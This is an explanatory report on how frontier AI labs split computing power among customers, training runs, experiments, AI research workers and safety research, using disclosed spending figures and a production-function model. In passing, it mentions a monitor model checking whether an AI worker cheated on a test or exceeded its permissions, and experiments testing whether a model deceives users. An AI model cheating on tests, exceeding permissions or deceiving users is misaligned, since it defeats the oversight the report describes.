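# How AI labs divide computing power between AI workers, experiments and safety research

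## What a lab's computing power is used for, and why the uses compete

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Almost everything they do runs on specialized chips in data centers, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. "Compute" is the field's term for the work these chips can do. Labs use compute to answer customers' questions, train the next model, test ideas for the one after it, and work on making the models safe. A growing share runs AI systems that do research and engineering themselves.

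The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to about 1.2 million. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The margins of error are wide, with a range for OpenAI of about 1.25 to 2.2 million. Both companies own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

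### Training, inference and experiments

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. The chips run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the model with its weights fixed, as when someone types a question and the chips compute an answer one fragment of text at a time. A lab trains a given model roughly once but runs inference for as long as anyone uses it.

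Experiments use chips for training and inference, as a lab's other work does, and differ only in their purpose, which is to learn something. Many experiments train a small model with one thing changed and compare it with one trained without the change. Others examine a finished model, for instance to see whether it deceives its users.

Training and inference are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training software adjusts its weights to favor what worked. Much of the compute goes into running the model on these attempts. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in a May 2026 podcast interview, which Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* transcribes. (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment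 where the model can act without affecting real systems.) Someone who sees only that a group of chips is running a model cannot easily tell whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a successor.

Labs and outside analysts measure compute in chip-hours, in arithmetic operations or in money, and the choice matters. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between the three like this:

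chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that a job reaches. In an invented example, a run needs 10^24 operations, and each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At 30 percent utilization, the run takes about 926,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.85 million. At 15 percent, it costs twice as much. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the first stage of training, and less for reinforcement learning. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a larger share of a lab's compute spending than of the operations it runs.

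### The uses to keep apart

| Use | What the chips do | Part of R&D compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | Run finished models for paying or free users | No |
| Final training run | Produce the version of a model that the lab releases | Yes |
| Experiments | Test research ideas | Yes |
| AI workers | Run AI systems that do research and engineering inside the lab | Yes |
| Safety research | Run experiments and AI workers meant to make models less likely to cause harm | Yes, and it overlaps the two rows above |
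| Monitoring | Check what models do | Depends on whether it checks AI workers or customers' use |
| Idle capacity | Wait for work | Depends on which team holds the chips |

R&D compute is all the computing power a lab uses to develop models. It includes the uses listed in the table, as well as generating artificial training data and training models that the public never sees. Denain and Wu found that the final training run took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined, though it gets most of the attention because it produces the model that is released.

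Safety research overlaps with the other two categories because it is a purpose, while running experiments and running AI workers are activities. A lab that lists all three side by side will count some chips twice unless it states its rule for assigning them. Capability research, which aims to make models more capable, is also a purpose, and it too is done through experiments and AI workers.

The safety share, meaning the fraction of compute that goes to safety research, also depends on which total it is measured against. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a hypothetical lab, assuming that it uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. That lab's safety share is 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of R&D compute (5 out of 55), and the lab could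 truthfully report either figure.

Idle capacity can mean chips with no job or chips holding a job that is stuck. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs among the reasons research gets less out of its chips than final training runs do.

### One idea's way through the lab

Suppose an AI worker is asked to reduce the computing power that training needs. It reads the logs of earlier runs, proposes showing the model its hardest texts last, writes the code, and finds and fixes a bug. All of that work is inference on one of the lab's own models, and it counts as AI-worker compute. If it takes 8 chips for 10 hours, it uses 80 chip-hours. The figures in this example are invented.

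The next step is a small test, which first waits in a queue. Any chips reserved for it that sit unused in the meantime are idle capacity. The test then trains a small model on 64 chips for 12 hours, which uses 768 chip-hours of experiment compute. The result looks good, but many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. A researcher therefore approves a confirming run on 2,000 chips for four days, which uses another 192,000 chip-hours of experiment compute.

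Meanwhile a second model, the monitor, checks the worker's log for signs that the worker cheated on the test or exceeded its permissions. Monitoring overhead is the compute used for such checks as a percentage of the compute being checked. An overhead of 5 percent on the worker's 80 chip-hours is 4 chip-hours. If the idea works, the lab includes it with many others in the next final training run, then uses the resulting model for customer inference.

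For this one idea, the worker's thinking uses almost none of the computing power. But most ideas fail the small test. If a lab must take a hundred ideas through the first steps to find one worth the large run, the thinking, monitoring and small tests add up to about 85,000 chip-hours, or 31 percent of the total. A lab could also let its workers think for longer and throw out bad ideas before testing them, which would change the split again.

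If the worker had been looking for a way to stop models from lying about their work, the lab would have run the same kinds of jobs on the same kinds of chips, but counted the worker and both tests as safety research.

### Why the uses compete

While a chip is running a safety experiment, it isn't serving a customer or testing a better training method. These uses compete because a lab that runs short of chips can't get more quickly. Rao's example was that nobody can buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the next week. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how labs buy capacity before they know what demand will be, and how paying customers run into usage limits and outages when labs guess too low.

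Contracts for computing power can commit a lab for years. Anthropic published its prospectus for a sale of shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. Forlini (2026) draws on it in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* and reports $417 billion of compute deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, with further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money however little its models are used, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Borrowing makes the commitments even harder to change. Epoch AI describes one arrangement in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease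 payments repay the debt.

Some contracts for computing power allow early exit. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. A lab's supply of computing power is therefore nearly fixed over weeks and somewhat adjustable over a few months. Because SpaceX can also give notice, Anthropic could lose those chips as quickly as it could give them up.

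A lab can move computing power within that stock from one use to another. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (one unit is as good as another), which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan, who quotes the phrase, also cites Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had. When a lab spends an hour of computing on safety research, it therefore gives up whatever the best rejected use of that hour would have brought in, which may be a good deal more than the rent on the chips. It gives up very little if the research runs on chips nobody else wants at that moment.

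The chips in the pool are not fully interchangeable, as Anthropic concedes. In the same filing, again as Gan reports it, the company warns that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A big training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Serving customers can work with smaller groups of chips, but it has to be quick and reliable, and it depends heavily on memory. A cluster built for training can often serve customers too, but at a higher cost. Code written for one maker's chips also does not run on another's without changes. Anthropic spent years on what it calls an orchestration layer, a system that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip, and Rao said the company can now use all three of its chip families for any of its work. A lab without such a system has several smaller pools. Even at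 Anthropic, a final training run must keep a large block of chips together until it finishes, so lending them out at busy hours is hardly practical.

### How companies make the decision

Rao's interview is the fullest account from an executive. He divided Anthropic's compute into model development, internal use by employees, and serving customers. The episode notes, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), mention daily meetings to allocate compute among these uses. Each team says what it would do with the chips, and the group then argues about returns. Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if customers become harder to serve. It also reserves compute for its employees, although Rao estimates that this compute could support billions of dollars of revenue. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*,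 reports that most of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, which is consistent with those priorities.

Buying computing power is a slower process. Rao's team draws up a range of growth scenarios for the next one to two years, which he calls a cone of uncertainty, and works out how much computing power each would require. Buying too much would bankrupt the company, while buying too little would leave it unable to serve its customers or keep up with its rivals. Rao said he spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute.

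Rao, a finance chief talking to investors a few months before a share sale, had reason to describe an orderly process, and he stressed how collaborative the meetings are. The division is still zero-sum on any given day. He argues more convincingly that it need not be zero-sum over a year, because research lets later models run on less computing power, which leaves more for other uses.

His three categories don't list safety research separately. It presumably belongs to model development or internal use, in which case the floor for model development protects safety work only if somebody defends it within that category. Internal use also covers more than AI workers. According to a written summary of the interview, Invest Like the Best's *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026), the heaviest user of Claude on Anthropic's finance team is the head of tax.

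Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reviewed its compute allocation budget every quarter. Half a dozen people familiar with the company's main long-term safety team told the magazine anonymously that under this budget the team received far less compute than OpenAI had publicly pledged in 2023. The mechanism they describe is believable, because OpenAI could cut back a one-time pledge at any later budget review.

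Going into 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a video that customer demand for products like image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* recounts. By that spring OpenAI had given up video generation to concentrate on its core language models, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. In Versolexis's transcript, Brockman explained that its Sora video models belong to a different branch of technology from the GPT series and that "pursuing both branches is very hard for us to do." The Sora research continued, now aimed at robotics. Dropping a product line is a less precise measure than a daily meeting, and probably frees more chips. In June 2026 Brockman said there would not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand, as Big Technology's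 *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports.

### The decisions, in order

Whoever sets the split faces roughly the following decisions. Their order matters because giving chips to one use means giving up what the others would have done with them.

1. Establish where the compute goes now, in one stated unit, with a rule for work that fits two categories.
2. Decide how much to buy for the next year or two, on which kinds of chips, and how much to pay for the right to cancel.
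3. Divide the stock between customers and R&D. This includes any floor that customer demand may not breach, and the blocks of chips that final training runs will need.
4. Divide the remaining research compute between AI workers and experiments. With too many workers, untested ideas pile up in the queue; with too few, chips wait for something worth testing.
5. Choose which experiments to run, how large to make them, and when to stop one that is going badly.
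6. Set the safety share, and say whether it is a fraction of all compute or of R&D compute.
7. Decide who gives up the chips for any increase in safety research, customers or capability research.
8. Decide how much of the AI workers' activity to monitor, and which budget pays for it.
9. Estimate how the new split changes the speed of AI progress. If the answer is unacceptable, go back to step 3.
10. Decide what to promise in public, in what words, and whom to let in to check.

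## Working out how a lab divides its compute today

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders mostly start with spending figures. A lab that rents its chips gets a bill for them, and its accountants separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and development. Journalists have obtained some of these figures, and publicly traded companies have to publish others. Some labs have also begun to release their own measurements.

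### Reading the accounts

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024 from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reports gave figures of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute. The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast.

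The estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is less direct. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and expected revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Epoch AI treated the other 60 percent, $2.7 billion, as spending on inference compute. If those direct costs include anything besides chips, the true figure is lower. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches the cloud bill that The Information reported for Anthropic in 2025. This supports the calculation but doesn't independently confirm it, because all the reported numbers came from the same outlet.

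MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Epoch AI could take their figures directly from the listing documents.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
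| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The last column depends heavily on how much a company sells. Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in that half-year, so it had few customers to serve, and its 95 percent is weak evidence of how a lab with a large business would divide its chips.

The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's inference shares may come mostly from accounting differences. Customers can use both companies' models through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the compute that serves these customers and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips, so this inference never appeared in its compute bill. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's use came to about a quarter of OpenAI's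 own compute. Adding a quarter to OpenAI's 2024 bill, all of it inference, raises the inference share from 26 to 41 percent, close to Anthropic's 40 percent in 2025. The years differ and the quarter is a high estimate, but the two companies may have divided their compute in much the same way, even though OpenAI appears to favor research more strongly in the raw figures.

The hosted compute could also be left out, because a lab may have no operational control over chips that a cloud provider runs and so may be unable to move them to research. Leaving them out makes sense when estimating what a lab could reallocate, but an estimate of all the compute used to run its models should include them.

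Newer totals are less detailed. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending at $16.3 billion in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024, but don't break it down by use. Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That expense is more than Anthropic's reported cloud bill for all of 2025. The filing is a preliminary prospectus, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change.

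Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan doesn't name the lab when giving this figure, but the filing Gan quotes elsewhere is Anthropic's.

If Gan's 27 percent applies to the whole $8.945 billion, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to 60 cents. Costs may have fallen that fast, since models get cheaper to run and Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously. But "customers" probably covers different things in the two calculations. Chips that serve free users, for example, fall outside Gan's 27 percent but count as customer inference under the definition used here.

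### How much of the R&D bill is the final training run

An outsider who knows the R&D bill also needs the cost of the final training runs to estimate how much of the bill went into released models. Companies almost never disclose that cost.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips that trained it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. This gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or about $390 million using the geometric midpoint of each input range. For GPT-4o and the other models released around that time, Epoch AI estimated the operations and converted them to dollars. The estimates for all the final runs total roughly $500 million, which Denain and Wu state as 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D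 compute spending in 2024.

Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for the two Chinese companies. They compared the R&D compute spending in the listing documents with the estimated cost of models released one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development months before the release. To see how much the result could vary, they drew utilization and chip prices at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times. In the median estimate, the models accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

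These percentages look more precise than they are. OpenAI's depends heavily on the guess about amortization. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over three years instead of two, R&D compute was $6 billion and the final runs took 8 percent. If the $1 billion was the full amount, the runs took 12 percent.

MiniMax's figure depends on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and their median of $18 million is about 40 percent of the company's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This adjusted share is too low because Denain and Wu removed the models' training costs but could not remove the research behind them from R&D spending.

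The sources also disagree about which period MiniMax's R&D compute spending covers. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives nearly the same amount, $142 million, for only the last nine of those months. One of the two figures is probably labeled with the wrong period. If the amount covers only nine months, the twelve-month total was larger and the share for final runs was smaller than 22.6 percent.

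Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees paid to outside compute providers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not list separately what it spent on that equipment for R&D. Any such spending would lower the 12.3 percent.

Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty because it uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that it reaches 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak rate, but their appendix gives a range of 1 to 10 percent. For a given number of operations, the lower range means the reinforcement-learning stage takes two to five times as much chip time, and labs now do much more reinforcement learning than in 2024.

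Even allowing for all of this, final runs took well under half of R&D compute spending at each company. It is unclear whether labs behind the frontier spend a larger share on them. In theory they should, since they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. To estimate the R&D budget behind a new model, there is evidence for multiplying its training cost by four and also for multiplying it by ten.

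### Why a share of spending is not a share of operations

All of these percentages are shares of money. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so a dollar spent on them usually buys more arithmetic. The conversion is

share of operations = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

where s is the final run's share of spending and r is the number of operations it gets per dollar, relative to the rest of R&D. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that r is 2. OpenAI's 9.6 percent of spending becomes 18 percent of operations, Z.ai's 12.3 percent becomes 22 and MiniMax's 22.6 percent becomes 37. If most of a final run is reinforcement learning, r may be close to 1 or even below it, and the adjustment disappears or reverses.

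Spending and chip-hours are normally better measures than operations for dividing a lab's chips, because a chip waiting on a failed job is as unavailable to everyone else as a busy one. Operations are better for measuring how much training a model received.

Spending can also be a misleading way to compare compute between labs. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Its compute measured by electrical power at the end of that year was about 75 percent of OpenAI's, according to a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors and that may be biased. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for computing because it relies on Amazon's and Google's chips. Its chips may also do less work per watt, or the two companies' accounts may cover different things. A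 dollar spent on safety research may therefore buy a different number of chip-hours at each lab.

### What the labs measure themselves

Accounts give a total for R&D but don't separate AI workers from experiments, or safety research from capability research. Only the lab has the records of which jobs ran on which chips.

Anthropic released figures from such records on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post covers how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. During the week of July 13 to 20, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute for safety research.

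Anthropic considers this a conservative figure, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The figure excludes work that advances both capability and safety, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a team can do a great deal of safety work on few chips.

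The strict rule for mixed work has an advantage for outsiders. If Anthropic had counted all work with some safety benefit, it could have reported a much higher number, and nobody outside could have told how much of it was relabeled capability research. The short measurement period is a bigger weakness. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of R&D compute in a week when a final training run uses 30. When the run ends, the lab moves those 30 units from R&D to serving customers. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6 to 8.6 percent, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. These numbers are invented, but a lab's big runs do start and stop, so outsiders can't work out the average share from one week.

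The post contains a second compute figure, 12 percent, which news outlets have reported in incompatible ways, neither of them implausible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute. IT之家 reports that 12 percent is the safety share within AI-driven work, twice the share in R&D as a whole. If the first report is right, a planner would know roughly how large the AI-driven part is. The second would leave its size unknown and would suggest that AI workers at Anthropic do proportionally more safety research than the rest of the lab.

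Even if EconoTimes is right, the meaning of the 12 percent depends on what "AI-driven" covers. In the invented example from the previous section, an AI worker used 80 chip-hours to develop an idea, its small test used 768, and a confirming run that a human researcher approved used 192,000. If only the chips that run the worker count, 0.04 percent of the compute for that idea is AI-driven. Including the small test raises the share to 0.4 percent. Including the confirming run as well, because the idea and the code came from the worker, raises it to 100 percent. So 12 percent could describe a lab that uses a lot of compute to run AI workers, or one that uses little to run them but lets them launch sizeable experiments. A planner who wants to divide compute between AI workers and experiments can't use the number without knowing which is true.

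The 12 percent is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based that estimate on a sample of about 15,000 R&D tasks, which it grouped into types and which Claude then graded by how much of the work AI does. The 26 percent is a share of work, not compute, and the two can differ widely because a task that takes a person a week may need almost no chips, while a training run that takes minutes to start may occupy thousands.

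OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This is the closest public figure to what a lab spends on running AI workers. It presumably leaves out the experiments those workers launch, since list prices apply to the use of models. Converting the figure into a share of the lab's compute requires three numbers that OpenAI did not publish with it: how many researchers there are, how far average use is above the median, and what the AI costs OpenAI to run compared with what customers pay.

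Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, the average equals the median, and running the models costs 40 percent of the list price. The bill over 365 days is then $876 million at list prices and $350 million at cost. The at-cost figure is about 2 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. If a few heavy users pull the average up to three times the median, the share is about 6 percent. All three inputs are invented, and OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is surely larger than the one for 2025, so the calculation mainly shows that a median is a poor guide to a total.

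Outsiders sometimes see more than this but aren't free to share it. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A lab could plausibly object to releasing detailed compute figures for the same reason. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report regularly on their compute use and that outside auditors check the reports.

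### Converting between denominators

Anthropic gives its safety share as a fraction of R&D compute. To compare it with a figure for all compute, multiply:

safety share of all compute = safety share of R&D compute × R&D share of all compute

If paying customers take 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending and everything else is R&D, the R&D share is 73 percent, and 6 percent of that is 4.4 percent of the total. If customers take 38 percent, the result is 3.7 percent. Epoch AI's split for 2025, which puts R&D at 60 percent, gives 3.6 percent. About 4 percent of all compute is therefore a reasonable summary.

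The estimate still multiplies two figures that measure different things. The 6 percent describes a week in July, while the filing's expenses cover the six months that ended on June 30, so the periods don't overlap. The filing is in dollars, and Anthropic's internal measurement may be in chip-hours or something else. The 73 percent also covers more than R&D. It includes whatever Anthropic spends on free users and on employees outside research, such as the tax department's use of Claude, and possibly on idle chips. If those uses came to 15 percent of the total (an invented figure), R&D would be 58 percent and the safety share 3.5 percent. The total bill also includes compute for safety classifiers, which Anthropic leaves out of the 6 percent.

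Each of these corrections to the denominator changes the result only a little. The rule for what counts as safety research matters much more. If mixed-purpose work takes 10 percent of R&D compute and Anthropic counted all of it as safety research, the safety share would rise from 6 to 16 percent of R&D compute, and from about 4 to about 12 percent of total compute, with no change in how the chips were used. When comparing two labs' safety shares, it is therefore more important to know how each lab counts mixed-purpose work than which denominator it uses.

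Converting a share of total compute into a share of R&D compute is just as useful. If R&D uses 73 percent of the total, a lab that promises 20 percent of all its compute to safety research is promising 27 percent of its R&D compute. If the lab later shifts chips from research to customers and R&D falls to 50 percent of the total, the same promise takes 40 percent of R&D compute.

### Labs inside larger companies

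Outsiders can't even work out what Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI spend on compute, because each is part of a larger company that allocates chips to it internally and whose accounts don't separate those chips from others. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the total compute available to each lab but calls its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain. It does not estimate how the labs divide that compute, and its spending breakdowns don't include any of the three.

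One difficulty is deciding which compute belongs to the lab when it is part of a larger company. Epoch AI tries to count frontier AI and basic research while leaving out the parent company's core business, such as the systems that recommend ads. It acknowledges that this division is imprecise and that it doesn't know how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's other products. For instance, when a Gemini model writes a summary above a page of search results, the compute could be counted as the lab's customer inference or as part of the search business's compute. That choice alone could substantially change the share of the lab's compute that goes to R&D.

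Chips that the parent company rents out also have to be subtracted. For example, the capacity that Google and SpaceX rent to Anthropic counts toward Anthropic's total.

Nearly all the figures a planner would want are therefore missing for these three labs: the split between customers and R&D, the portion of R&D compute that goes to final training runs, the compute used to run AI workers, and the share that goes to safety research. Estimating their split from the companies with known figures doesn't help much, since those companies' R&D shares range from 60 to 95 percent.

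## Dividing research compute between AI workers and experiments

After a lab sets aside compute for customers and its final training run, most of the rest goes to AI workers and experiments. Workers produce ideas and code, and experiments show which ideas work. Each can partly replace the other. A worker that thinks for longer may design a smaller test, or find the answer in the results of an old run. A lab with spare chips can try twenty variants of an idea without thinking hard about any of them. The best division depends mostly on how far workers and experiments can replace each other, which nobody has measured well.

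### The production function

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. The usual one for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

research effort = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labor, E is experiment compute, and α is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort. The progress that a given amount of effort produces depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find.

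The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per unit of labor. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^α·E^(1−α). At σ = 0 more labor is worthless without more experiments, and vice versa.

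If labor (L) and experiment compute (E) are complements, even unlimited labor can't push research effort past a ceiling while experiment compute stays fixed. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If L and E start out equal, the ceiling is 32 times the starting effort. At σ = 0.5, it is only twice the starting effort. People who agree that the inputs are complements can therefore still disagree widely about the value of adding labor.

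The value of α depends on the units used to measure labor and experiment compute. If today's amount of each is set to 1, α is the percentage by which effort rises when labor rises by 1 percent.

### The best split

Let a be the share of R&D compute that runs workers, and suppose for now that the rest all goes to experiments. If the lab has C units of compute and each unit yields A units of labor, then L = A·a·C and E = (1−a)·C. At the best split, the last unit of compute adds as much to effort in one use as it would in the other:

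α·A·L^(ρ−1) = (1−α)·E^(ρ−1)

Substituting for L and E makes C cancel, so the best split doesn't depend on how much compute the lab has:

(a/(1−a))^(1−ρ) = (α/(1−α))·A^ρ

Raising both sides to the power σ gives the result, because ρσ equals σ−1:

a/(1−a) = (α/(1−α))^σ · A^(σ−1)

A planner who thinks today's split is about right doesn't need to estimate α. When workers improve, the planner should multiply the current ratio of worker compute to experiment compute by the factor by which A increased, raised to the power σ−1.

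Suppose α is 0.5 and A rises from 1 to 4 because the models have become more capable or need less compute to run. At A = 1, the best split is half and half for any value of σ. The table shows the best split at A = 4 and the results of choosing a different one, with effort before the improvement set to 1.

| True σ | Workers' best share at A = 4 | Effort if workers get 33% | Effort if workers get 50% | Effort if workers get 80% |
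|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.78 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.94 | 2.25 | 2.50 |

When AI workers become more productive, the best share of compute to give them can fall. At σ = 0.5 their share falls from 50 to 33 percent, but the lab still gets 2.7 times as much labor as before because each chip yields four times as much. Workers that write four times as many training scripts an hour leave four times as many waiting for chips, so the lab gains more from running those scripts than from writing even more. At σ = 2, better workers can predict many results without running the experiments, so it makes sense to move chips from experiments to workers.

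Giving workers too much compute is a worse mistake than giving them too little. A lab that gives workers 80 percent when σ is really 0.5 gets less done than it did before its workers improved. A lab that gives them 33 percent when σ is really 2 loses 22 percent of the best achievable effort. Keeping the old half-and-half split loses about 10 percent in either case. Because σ is so uncertain, there is a decent argument for changing the split slowly.

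Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies the same mathematics to people's time. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and calculates that they would now spend 17 percent of it coding if σ between coding and other research work is 0.5, 50 percent if σ is 1, and 83 percent if σ is 2. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding, and so puts σ at 0.5 or above. This elasticity is between two kinds of labor, so it can't be used as the elasticity between labor and experiments. But a lab could try the same inference on its compute records if it believes its split of compute was close to optimal both before and after its AI workers improved.

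### Human staff

Labs also employ people. If a human researcher and some number of AI workers are interchangeable, labor becomes L = H + A·a·C, where H is the human contribution, and the best split satisfies

L/E = (A·α/(1−α))^σ

The right-hand side is the amount of labor the lab wants per unit of experiment compute. People supply some of this labor, so AI workers need to supply only the rest.

Suppose that H is half of C and α is again 0.5. The workers' best share at A = 1 is then 25 percent instead of 50. When A rises to 4, the share rises to 78 percent if σ is 2 and to 44 percent if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, the share is zero until A exceeds 0.25, peaks at about 27 percent when A is around 2, returns to 25 percent at A = 4, and falls to 17.5 percent at A = 16. A lab can therefore be right to give its workers much more compute this year and less in a few years.

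The share of compute going to AI workers can rise very quickly at first. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have been 1 percent or less at the start of the year. Such growth is consistent with all three values of σ, because under each of them AI workers go from not being worth running to being worth a good deal.

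AI workers are not really interchangeable with people. Cunningham and colleagues mention that they may lack research taste, the knack of choosing what is worth trying. If people have to approve every large experiment, their attention can become the scarcest input, and extra compute then helps little, whether it goes to AI workers or to experiments.

### Many cheap workers or a few costly ones

A is the number of workers a chip can run multiplied by the labor each one supplies, so a lab can raise it by running more copies of a smaller model or by using a larger model that does better work. Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's quality by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Using older estimates from Epoch AI, they find that a one-point gain is equivalent to increasing the compute used to run workers by 16 to 35 percent (a factor of e^0.15 to e^0.3).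 They put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

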